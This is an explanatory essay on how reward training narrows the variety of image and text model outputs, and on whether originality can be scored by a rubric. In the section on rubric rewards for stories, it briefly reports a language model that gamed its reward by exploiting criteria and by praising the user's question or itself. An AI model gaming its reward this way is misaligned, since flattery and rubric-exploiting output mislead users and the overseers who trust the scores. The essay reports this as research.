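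Training on explicit criteria could make images look alike because judge models may make more mistakes about some styles than about others. Suppose a judge correctly passes photographs on 98 percent of criteria and woodcuts on only 90 percent, although both deserve to pass them all. With β at 0.02, this gap of 0.08 in average score means that the best policy makes photographs about 55 times as common relative to woodcuts as they were before training. Methods that use the judge's probability of answering "yes", as AutoRubric-T2I does, can cause the same problem even when the judge makes no outright mistakes, because they give each criterion a graded score instead of a pass or fail.

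GRPO can magnify a single mistake by the judge, because it rescales the rewards within each group. If three images in a group of four meet all ten criteria and the judge wrongly fails the fourth, a woodcut, on one criterion, the woodcut gets the same advantage as if it had failed all ten.

Criteria may also specify a visual style, as RubricRL's craft criterion does by requiring realistic shadows. In the table above, failing just one such criterion reduces woodcuts from a quarter of the outputs to one in 450, even though the developer may have intended only to rule out rendering faults.

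Finally, styles with equal rewards can drift apart during training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the way training weights its updates. A model learns most about the outputs it produces most often, so a common style gains more from each success than a rare one. For outcomes *i* and *j* with probabilities *p* and advantages *A*, they derive

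$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_iA_i - p_jA_j$$

Suppose 30 percent of a model's posters are acceptable photographs, 20 percent are acceptable woodcuts and 50 percent are failures. Every acceptable poster earns the same reward, and failures earn none. By this equation, when training has reduced the failures to 1 percent, photographs make up about 82 percent of the posters and woodcuts 17 percent. The ratio of photographs to woodcuts has risen from 1.5 to almost 5, even though both earn the same reward.

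Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe training with another equation, in which the ratio changes only if the rewards differ:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = r_i - r_j$$

The same posters would then end up at about 59 percent photographs and 40 percent woodcuts, which preserves the original ratio. The equations give different results because they assume different ways of adjusting the probabilities. In a real image network, styles share billions of parameters, so neither equation describes it exactly. Sinha and colleagues observed the collapse in an artificial task where a program moves around a grid with several equally rewarding corners. With GRPO, most outputs landed in one corner, even with a bonus for random exploration. The team also tested language models and molecule generators, but not image models.

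In theory, a penalty for diverging from the reference model should restore the original proportions of equally rewarded styles. But Liu, Li and colleagues point out that training estimates this penalty from images the current model produces, so once woodcuts stop appearing, the penalty can't bring them back. Small groups of images often contain no woodcuts even while the style is still fairly common. If a quarter of the outputs are woodcuts, a group of four contains none 32 percent of the time.

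### How much variety image models lose

Liu, Li and colleagues measured the loss of diversity for several training methods, including their own, DRIFT. The table shows their results for SD3.5 Medium trained on PickScore. Coverage is roughly the share of the original model's range that the new model still reaches, so the original model scores 1 by definition. The Vendi scores are high because they cover larger sets of images.

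| Training | PickScore, rescaled from 0 to 1 | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.647 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with a penalty for leaving the reference model | 0.74 | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.440 | 42.6 | 0.13 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

Ordinary GRPO cut the DreamSim distance by about 40 percent and the Vendi score by half. The penalty helped only slightly, at least at the strength tested. Training on HPSv2 reduced variety by a similar amount, as did training the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The original model's PickScore was so low that some of the lost variety must have been bad images, but the measures can't distinguish the loss of bad images from the loss of styles.

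DiverseGRPO, which Liu, Huang and colleagues released in December 2025, adds a reward for being unusual within a group. It sorts the images for one prompt into clusters by DreamSim distance and gives each image a bonus of

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

where *N* is the number of images and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number in the image's cluster. If 12 of 16 elephants face the viewer, three stand at an angle and one appears from the side, their bonuses are 1.15, 2.31 and 4. The method multiplies the bonus by 0.7 and adds it to the quality score. In the researchers' own example, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the model went on producing such views later in training.

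The method also protects the early steps of image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and the early steps largely determine the composition. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66 percent of the variety between images. The usual penalty is weakest in those steps, so they made it stronger in the first four and removed it afterwards.

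Together, the changes raised DreamSim distance by 14 to 19 percent in three experiments with two image models, with almost no change in the quality scores. But the baseline was GRPO without a penalty for leaving the reference model, which the researchers omitted because it slows improvement. They don't report the DreamSim distance of the untrained models, so these figures don't show how much of the original variety survived. DRIFT's table gives a better estimate of that, 68 percent for DiverseGRPO. The distances aren't comparable between the papers. For the same image model trained on the same reward with ordinary GRPO, one paper reports 0.128 and the other 0.376, presumably because they used different prompts and lengths of training.

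DRIFT, first released in January 2026, combines several measures. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, so that a few extreme rewards don't dominate an update. It adds noise to the numerical form of the prompt during training, which widens the range of images the model tries. Adding noise only after training brought no noticeable benefit. DRIFT also rewards each image for its distance from others in its group, up to a limit, because the most unusual image in a group may be broken.

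Liu, Li and colleagues present a proof that this last reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That is hard to accept, because by their own equations the reward adds up to the variety of the finished images. It therefore changes what training aims for, as any remedy for sameness must. Their most impressive figure, an average improvement of 81 percent over other methods, is for coverage, which rose from about 0.1 to 0.17, compared with 1 for the untrained model. DRIFT reduces the loss of variety but still loses over a quarter of the DreamSim distance.

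Sinha and colleagues propose a simpler correction, which divides an outcome's reward by how often it appears in the group. In their analysis, training then converges to probabilities proportional to reward. The four graded jazz posters would have shares of 24, 24, 25 and 27 percent, instead of photographs having 93 percent. But a type of poster that scored only 0.45 would still appear half as often as one that scored 0.90, so the correction would keep many mediocre images.

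### When variety survives

Two studies from 2026 found almost no loss. Neither changed the image model, and both altered only the random noise from which it starts.

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, trained a small add-on that nudges the starting noise towards higher rewards, with a penalty for large nudges. They tested it on 100 prompts with eight images each, using the fast image model SDXL-Turbo:

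| Reward used in training | Change in that reward | LPIPS variety kept | DINO variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.12 to 6.18 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| PickScore | 21.86 to 22.33 | 101.2% | 99.5% |
| ImageReward | 0.97 to 1.20 | 104.9% | 105.5% |

The gains in reward are small, especially for the aesthetic predictor, and a model that has hardly changed should keep its variety. The researchers also measured variety only up to step 800, although their settings list 5,000 training steps. Up to that step, the penalty in the formula for the best policy may still have mattered more than the reward.

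The other result comes from *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026), in which Hwang and Sung adjusted the noise for each image separately over 200 steps, while keeping its statistics close to those of ordinary random noise. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.99 to 8.91 and the Vendi score rose slightly, from 6.42 to 6.97, so small gains in aesthetic score can't explain why the images stayed diverse. Each search starts from its own noise and has no effect on the others. In reward training, by contrast, every high-scoring image changes the parameters that produce all later images, so one photograph that happens to score well can make later images more likely to be photographs. Separate searches take almost four minutes of computation per image.

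The evidence on variety is also less direct here. Hwang and Sung calculated the Vendi score over 1,125 images together, so differences between prompts may hide similarity among images from the same prompt. They also report the distance between two collections of images, which was 14.5 for two ordinary sets and 26.8 for an ordinary set and an optimized one. The optimized images may all have moved towards a common look while remaining different from one another.

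Even when training changes the image model, how much variety remains depends heavily on the training method, not only on the reward. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic predictor with several methods, all of which included a penalty for diverging from the reference model. One existing method reached an aesthetic score of 7.80 with a DreamSim distance of 0.24, where a higher distance means more varied images. Their own method reached 7.87 with a distance of 0.53.

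Kang and colleagues' method reuses varied images from earlier in training and gives the early steps of generation less influence on the update, on the grounds that those steps have little effect on the final image. DiverseGRPO, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, also limits how much training changes the early steps, but on the grounds that they have a large effect. The measurement in *DiverseGRPO* supports the second explanation, at least for variety. Both methods may work because they leave the original model's range of compositions mostly unchanged.

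### The missing test of rubrics

All these image experiments used scalar rewards, such as PickScore and the LAION predictor. Direct measurements of variety under rubric rewards are hard to find, so the advantage of checklists in the four-style example is still a prediction. AutoRubric-T2I's style-following scores offer indirect support, because they fell under scalar rewards but not under learned criteria. However, these scores don't measure variety within a style, so a model could score well by producing the same watercolour every time a prompt requests one.

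To compare rubrics with scalar scores fairly, researchers would train one copy of the same image model on each and choose versions that people find equally good. Otherwise, the reward that changed the model less would seem better at preserving variety. The researchers should use prompts that leave the style open and compare images generated from the same starting noise before and after training.

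Criteria could also apply to a whole set of images instead of each one. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), each criterion's score comes from the image that best meets it, and the set's reward is the average of these scores. One experiment trains SD3.5 Medium with criteria for red, green, blue, warm, cool, bright and dark images. No single image can do well on all seven, so a high-scoring set needs several kinds of image. In a simpler simulation with nine possible outcomes, a reward for one favourite outcome concentrated the outputs on it, whereas the set-based reward spread them over all nine and raised the rarest outcome's share from 1 percent to 11 percent. The developer still has to list in advance the kinds of variety that matter.

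### Sameness that training on criteria didn't cause

Image models can be repetitive before a developer adds any new reward. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, generated sets of four images for the same prompt with SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell. The average Vendi score was 2.0 for both, out of a possible 4. Both are fast versions that imitate slower models in a few steps, and that conversion may have reduced variety. Kim and colleagues preserved 99.2 percent of LPIPS variety, but they also used SDXL-Turbo, which probably had rather little variety to begin with.

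SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell can evidently still produce much of the variety missing from their usual output. When Harrington and colleagues adjusted the starting noise to make the four images differ more, SDXL-Turbo's Vendi score rose to 4.0 and its HPSv2 score rose slightly. FLUX.1 schnell's Vendi score rose to 2.75, while its HPSv2 score fell slightly.

Images for different prompts are most noticeably alike when the prompts give the model little to work with. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes pictures that the image generator Midjourney returns for quite different prompts when it doesn't recognize the words. One is a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Adding a style to the prompt changes how the picture looks, but the woman and the bird remain. Abstract words have a similar effect. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for picturing abstract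 concepts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 repeated wedding rings and hearts across three attempts at "marriage", and kept returning to open arms or released birds for "freedom". Other models used different images, so the words didn't force the choice. But for "oath" and "promise", three models all used overlapping motifs such as clasped hands and rings.

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), Stable Diffusion XL drew an image from a prompt, the model LLaVA described the image, and the description became the next prompt. After 100 rounds, 700 such loops with varied starting prompts had ended in 12 dominant motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Raising the randomness of the models' choices didn't prevent this. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then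 reproduce them*, the researchers got the same pattern with four image models and four captioning models. In longer loops, a picture could stay stable for hundreds of rounds and then switch suddenly to another generic motif.

The loops contain no reward, so reward training during the experiment can't have caused the convergence. Hintze attributes it largely to the training images, which reflect what people like to photograph. That is plausible, but each caption also leaves out details, which the image model then has to replace with something likely. The loops exaggerate the effect compared with ordinary use, in which a person writes the prompt and may reject a dull result. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that a similar loop starts to settle within a few rounds, but it compared each image with the one before, so it doesn't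 show whether different loops end up producing similar images.

Less evidence exists on whether people make more similar images when they use AI, since most research on this question concerns writing. How similar their images are will depend on the model, how differently they word their prompts, and which outputs they keep.

The formula for the best policy offers a way to separate the contributions of the reference model and the reward. For two styles *i* and *j*,

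$$\ln\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi^*_j} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},j}} + \frac{r_i - r_j}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with photographs 60 percent of the time and woodcuts 5 percent, a ratio of 12 to 1. If photographs score 0.05 higher and β is 0.02, the reward multiplies that ratio by about 12.2, to about 146 to 1. The reference model and the reward then contribute about equally to the final ratio. The reference model's share includes the effects of training data, earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Outsiders can't make this calculation for commercial models such as Midjourney and GPT-Image-2 without a version from before reward training, so they can't confidently attribute those models' repeated motifs to either the reference model or the reward.

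A checklist that all styles passed would make the second term zero and leave the first unchanged. Training would preserve whatever variety the reference model had, but a model that nearly always drew rings for "marriage" would keep drawing them. A criterion requiring the concept to be easy to recognize might make the rings more common, because a judge model can identify a marriage more easily from two rings than from an old couple washing dishes.

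## Can originality be written into a rubric?

If an image model answers every prompt about marriage with wedding rings, its developer could add a criterion that rewards originality. The developer would then have to define originality and decide how a judge model could recognize it in a single image.

Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty combined with value. This excludes random static, which is new but worthless, and an exact copy of a good poster, which isn't new. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2019) describes this two-part definition as by far the most common. It develops a three-part definition from the criteria for patents, which also require that an invention not be obvious to people in the field.

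A weighted sum doesn't fit either definition, because a high score for novelty can make up for a lack of value. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean instead:

$$C = N^{w}\,V^{1-w}$$

Here *N* is novelty and *V* is value, both between 0 and 1, and *w* is the weight of novelty. Suppose *w* is 0.5. A nearly meaningless poster with 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for value gets 0.3, while a poster with 0.5 for both gets 0.5. A plain average would give both posters 0.5. Someone still has to score each poster's novelty and value.

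### Genius and its imitators

Kant combined similar requirements when he described genius, the talent he thought all fine art depends on. He held that its first property is originality. But since there can also be "original nonsense", he thought a work of genius must also be a model that others can judge by and learn from.

Kant denied that anyone could state the rule for an original work of art beforehand. He thought Newton could explain every step of his discoveries, so that a student could learn them all, but Homer could not have explained how his ideas came together because he didn't know. In Kant's view, other people can extract a rule only from the finished work, and the artists who follow that rule form a school. Some of them copy even the master's faults, and others try to be different for its own sake, which Kant called mannerism.

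If Kant is right, a rubric drawn from admired posters describes the style of one school. Training on it could produce competent work in that style, but it might penalize the next departure from it. But Kant's argument is mainly about making art, and a criterion is only needed for recognizing originality. Someone who could never have painted *Guernica* may still see that it is original. Kant also thought that every art has a mechanical part that follows rules, and that when genius and taste conflict, the artist should give up some of the genius. He would probably have let a developer put coherence before originality.

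### New compared with what?

A judge can check whether a poster is legible by looking at that poster. Whether it is new depends on which other posters exist. Suppose a model draws the bell of a trumpet as a full moon in one jazz poster out of 1,024. A common measure of how surprising a feature is, in bits, is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

where *p* is the share of posters that have it. The moon scores 10 bits. If a judge model rewards the moon until half of the posters have one, the surprise falls to 1 bit. The judge's score stays the same, because it sees one poster at a time and its parameters don't change during the training.

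A developer could compare each output with an archive of earlier work. DiverseGRPO gives a bonus to unusual images, but it compares each image only with others generated for the same prompt, so an image based on a very old idea can get the bonus if that idea is rare among them.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger archive of text, a collection of trillions of words, to measure how improbable an expression's wording was. Then 26 professional writers read passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and from two open language models, and judged whether selected expressions made sense on their own, made sense in context and were novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

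About 91 percent of the expressions in the quarter with the most improbable wording did not count as creative, partly because creative expressions are rare. The writers found only about 7 percent of all the expressions novel. The measure also missed many good expressions, as a quarter of the creative ones had more predictable wording than average. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for what it foreshadowed, although it consists of ordinary word sequences.

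In the open models' passages, expressions with more improbable wording were less likely to make sense in context. The human authors' passages showed no such relationship. Rewarding these models for improbable wording would therefore probably produce more of what Kant called "original nonsense".

### Agreement without stated criteria

The psychologist Teresa Amabile found a way to measure creativity without defining it. In her consensual assessment technique, published in 1982, people do the same task, such as making a collage or writing a poem, and experts in the field rate how creative each result is. The experts work separately, see the results in different random orders and compare the results only with one another. Nobody trains the experts or tells them what to look for. If they agree well enough, their ratings serve as the measure.

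Researchers usually report this agreement as Cronbach's alpha and require at least 0.70. Cseh and Jeffries (2019) review the results in *A Scattered CAT*. Psychologists who rated children's collages reached 0.73, and art teachers reached 0.88. Ten poets who rated more than 200 poems reached 0.83. On the same poems, 106 college students reached 0.94, but only 0.53 when the researchers cut the group to ten.

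The students' figures differ so much because alpha describes the reliability of a panel's average, which improves as the panel grows. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two of them, then, for standardized ratings,

$$\alpha = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Solving for *r* gives about 0.33 for the poets and 0.10 for ten students. So even the poets agreed only modestly as individuals.

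The technique has several weaknesses. Cseh and Jeffries point out that researchers differ over who counts as an expert, how many judges to use and what scale to give them. Expertise doesn't always improve agreement. In one study, three experts and three novices agreed equally well when they rated fashion illustrations. Judges may also stop comparing items carefully when they get tired, and in another study each judge apparently gave 3,564 ratings.

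Experts can share a blind spot, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. Juries of the Paris Salon repeatedly rejected paintings by artists who later became famous as Impressionists. The risk is greatest with original work, because experts learned their standards from earlier work.

The technique shows that a developer can collect useful ratings of creativity without first writing criteria. The poets may still all have applied the same unstated criteria, and a method such as AutoRubric-T2I could search for them. But any criteria it found would describe only what one panel considered creative in one set of poems. The ratings are also relative to the set being judged, so if 16 posters all use the moon trumpet, one will still be rated the most creative.

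Amabile also advised researchers studying a new kind of task to have judges rate technical execution and aesthetic appeal separately, to make sure that "creativity" isn't just another name for those qualities. A developer can run the same check on an originality criterion. If its scores nearly match those for visual appeal, it adds little to the rubric.

### A grader for web pages

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a system that grades web pages on four criteria, including originality. One copy of the company's model, Claude, writes a page. Another copy opens the page in a browser, tries it out, scores it and writes a critique, which the first copy uses to revise the page. This loop doesn't change the model's parameters. The criteria affect the pages only through what the model reads, so we can't infer from the results what reward training on the same criteria would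 do.

| Criterion | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Design quality | A page that feels like "a coherent whole rather than a collection of parts", with a distinct mood and identity |
| Originality | "Evidence of custom decisions", as opposed to "template layouts, library defaults, and AI-generated patterns" |
| Craft | Typographic hierarchy, consistent spacing, colour harmony and contrast: "a competence check rather than a creativity check" |
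| Functionality | Whether users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing |

The engineer gave design quality and originality more weight than craft and functionality because Claude already did well on the latter two, but the account gives no numbers. Part of the originality criterion is easy to apply. Unmodified stock components and purple gradients over white cards fail. The rest requires that a human designer recognize deliberate creative choices, which leaves the standard to expert judgment, much as Amabile did. To convey that standard, the engineer showed the grader examples with detailed scores that reflected the engineer's own preferences.

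Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, and the pages became more elaborate, but the engineer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. In the most striking run, Claude was asked to make a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, it had made a polished, dark landing page. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries.

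The wording of the criteria influenced the pages even before the first critique, because the copy of Claude that wrote the pages had also read the criteria. Its first drafts were better than pages it made without them. One phrase, "the best designs are museum quality", made the pages converge on a particular look, presumably because "museum" suggests a style as well as a standard. A developer who adds such praise to a rubric may be specifying a style without meaning to.

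The account is a useful description of a method but a weak test of it, because the same engineer wrote the criteria, adjusted the grader and judged the results, and the museum website is a single example.

### Rubric rewards for stories

Researchers used rubric rewards for creative writing a few months before RubricRL applied them to images. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model using more than 10,000 rubrics but only about 5,000 training examples. The model's score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on Creative Writing V3 and from 75.7 to 80.1 on WritingBench. Language models grade both benchmarks, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences common to judge models.

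One of the rubrics describes a plain narrative style with short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and it forbids clichés and generic statements about life. Huang and colleagues asked the trained model when it had felt most alive. The model described a solo trek in the Swiss Alps, with the line "My body was a symphony of ache" and an ending about "the wild, untamed spirit that lives in all of us". Both phrases are the sort of cliché the rubric forbids. Either the judge missed them or the penalty for them was too small. This is only one answer, but the researchers chose it to show that the method works.

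A narrower ban was more successful. Early in training, Huang and colleagues' model learned to get high scores by exploiting particular criteria. They then gave zero to any answer that opened by praising the user's question or that praised itself, and training became more stable. A judge can detect these habits from a few typical phrases, but recognizing a metaphor as a cliché requires information about how often other writers use it.

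Huang and colleagues also found that training for creativity can make a model worse at following instructions. Training only on the creativity and empathy rubrics lowered the model's scores on two instruction-following tests by about 6 points each. They therefore trained the model to follow instructions first and added the creative tasks later.

Papers from 2026 on creative-writing rewards treat originality cautiously. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes 13 criteria for stories, with a new one added every 100 training steps. The first is whether the story fits the prompt, and originality comes last, at step 1,200, so that training doesn't increase novelty at the expense of coherence. The reward for long stories in *POLARIS* (2026) includes a criterion for "predictability and cliché" that covers formulaic plots. In *Writer-R1* (2026), each prompt has its own rubric, and the reward is the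 number of points earned divided by the number available. If originality were one of ten equally weighted criteria, a story that got no points for it could still score 0.9.

*RISE-RL* (2026) reports that ordinary rubric training made a small model's stories less coherent and weakened their style. Giving the model selective guidance from the rubric during training improved all five measures of quality. It also raised a diversity score, based on six stories per prompt, by 5.8 percent over the untrained model.

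These rewards work only if the judge can tell originality from nonsense. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes how Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain past a surveillance camera, then made versions with more and more film-noir atmosphere, bodily references and technical jargon. The models gave high marks for literary quality even to near-gibberish about an "eschaton pooling in existential void".

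Saakyan and colleagues got more encouraging results on a separate set of texts, where a judge model's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than the statistical measure did. The two findings are compatible because ordinary fiction contains little of the nonsense that Heilig wrote. But a model in training could learn to produce such nonsense if the judge rewarded it.

Original work may also divide readers, as unconventional photographs divided the raters of the AVA dataset. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of many language model responses. Judge models matched these ratings less well when people disagreed about responses of similar overall quality.

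### Better stories that are more alike

Readers can find each story in a set original without noticing that the stories resemble one another. In an early experiment with GPT-4, Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help. The table compares the assisted groups with the unaided one:

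| Measure | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating (suitability for the audience and for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

Each reader saw only six randomly chosen stories and so had little chance to notice the similarity. But the increase in similarity was modest. People also wrote these stories themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how similar a model's own stories would be.

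Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and converted the responses into lists of numbers to measure their similarity. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses. Responses to a prompt for a metaphor about time fell into two main groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

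Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these prompts would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, and found one dominant idea rather than two:

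| Time compared to | Share of 750 responses |
|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% |
| A pickpocket | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The shares total more than 100 percent because some responses offered several metaphors. A judge that read "time is a pickpocket" by itself might well call it original, yet about one response in six used it. Neither study compares models before and after reward training, so neither shows whether rubrics or other rewards caused the repetition.

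There is little recent evidence about which texts readers prefer when they don't know whether a person or an AI wrote them. *LLM Creative Writing* (Persico-Shammas, 2026) discusses a *New York Times* quiz in which, according to the newspaper, many people preferred AI-generated writing to human writing. Persico-Shammas preferred the human texts every time. People who choose to take a quiz may not represent readers in general, and readers can prefer a passage without finding it original.

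The professional writers in Saakyan and colleagues' study were less impressed by AI. In a small follow-up, their odds of judging an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human authors, but each model supplied only five passages. Neither comparison isolates the effect of rubric training.

### Forbidding clichés or demanding novelty

A ban on clichés is easier to apply than a demand for novelty because it can name something definite, such as a purple gradient. But a list of clichés goes out of date. Mintlify's *Frontend design* reproduces design instructions for Claude that ban the common fonts Inter, Roboto and Arial, and also Space Grotesk, because it keeps appearing in the model's designs. A similar list for the product Claude Design, quoted in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, includes the font Fraunces. The model presumably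 used fonts like Space Grotesk and Fraunces as alternatives to the more common ones.

Banning the most common choice doesn't necessarily increase variety. Suppose a model uses four fonts, for 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of its pages. Two random pages then share a font 42 percent of the time. If the developer bans the first font and the others keep their relative proportions, the second font rises to 50 percent, and two pages match 37.5 percent of the time. If she bans the second font as well, the remaining two each appear on half the pages, and two pages match 50 percent of the time.

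A demand for novelty can encourage solutions that no list of bans would suggest, such as the museum website's three-dimensional room. But a model can also satisfy the demand with nonsense or with a trick the judge happens to like. Anthropic's *Frontend Design* promises unexpected font pairings, asymmetry and elements that break the grid, but these features become another template if every page has them.

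The evidence so far favours using bans as vetoes, as Huang and colleagues did with self-praise and Ban and colleagues did with garbled text in images. Novelty should count only for outputs that make sense and do what the prompt asked. To score novelty, the judge needs to compare each output with an archive that includes the model's own recent work and that the developer keeps up to date. Experts could periodically rate a batch of outputs without seeing the criteria, to check whether the high-scoring ones still seem creative. They could not tell whether a work is exemplary in Kant's sense, because that depends partly on what other artists later do with it.
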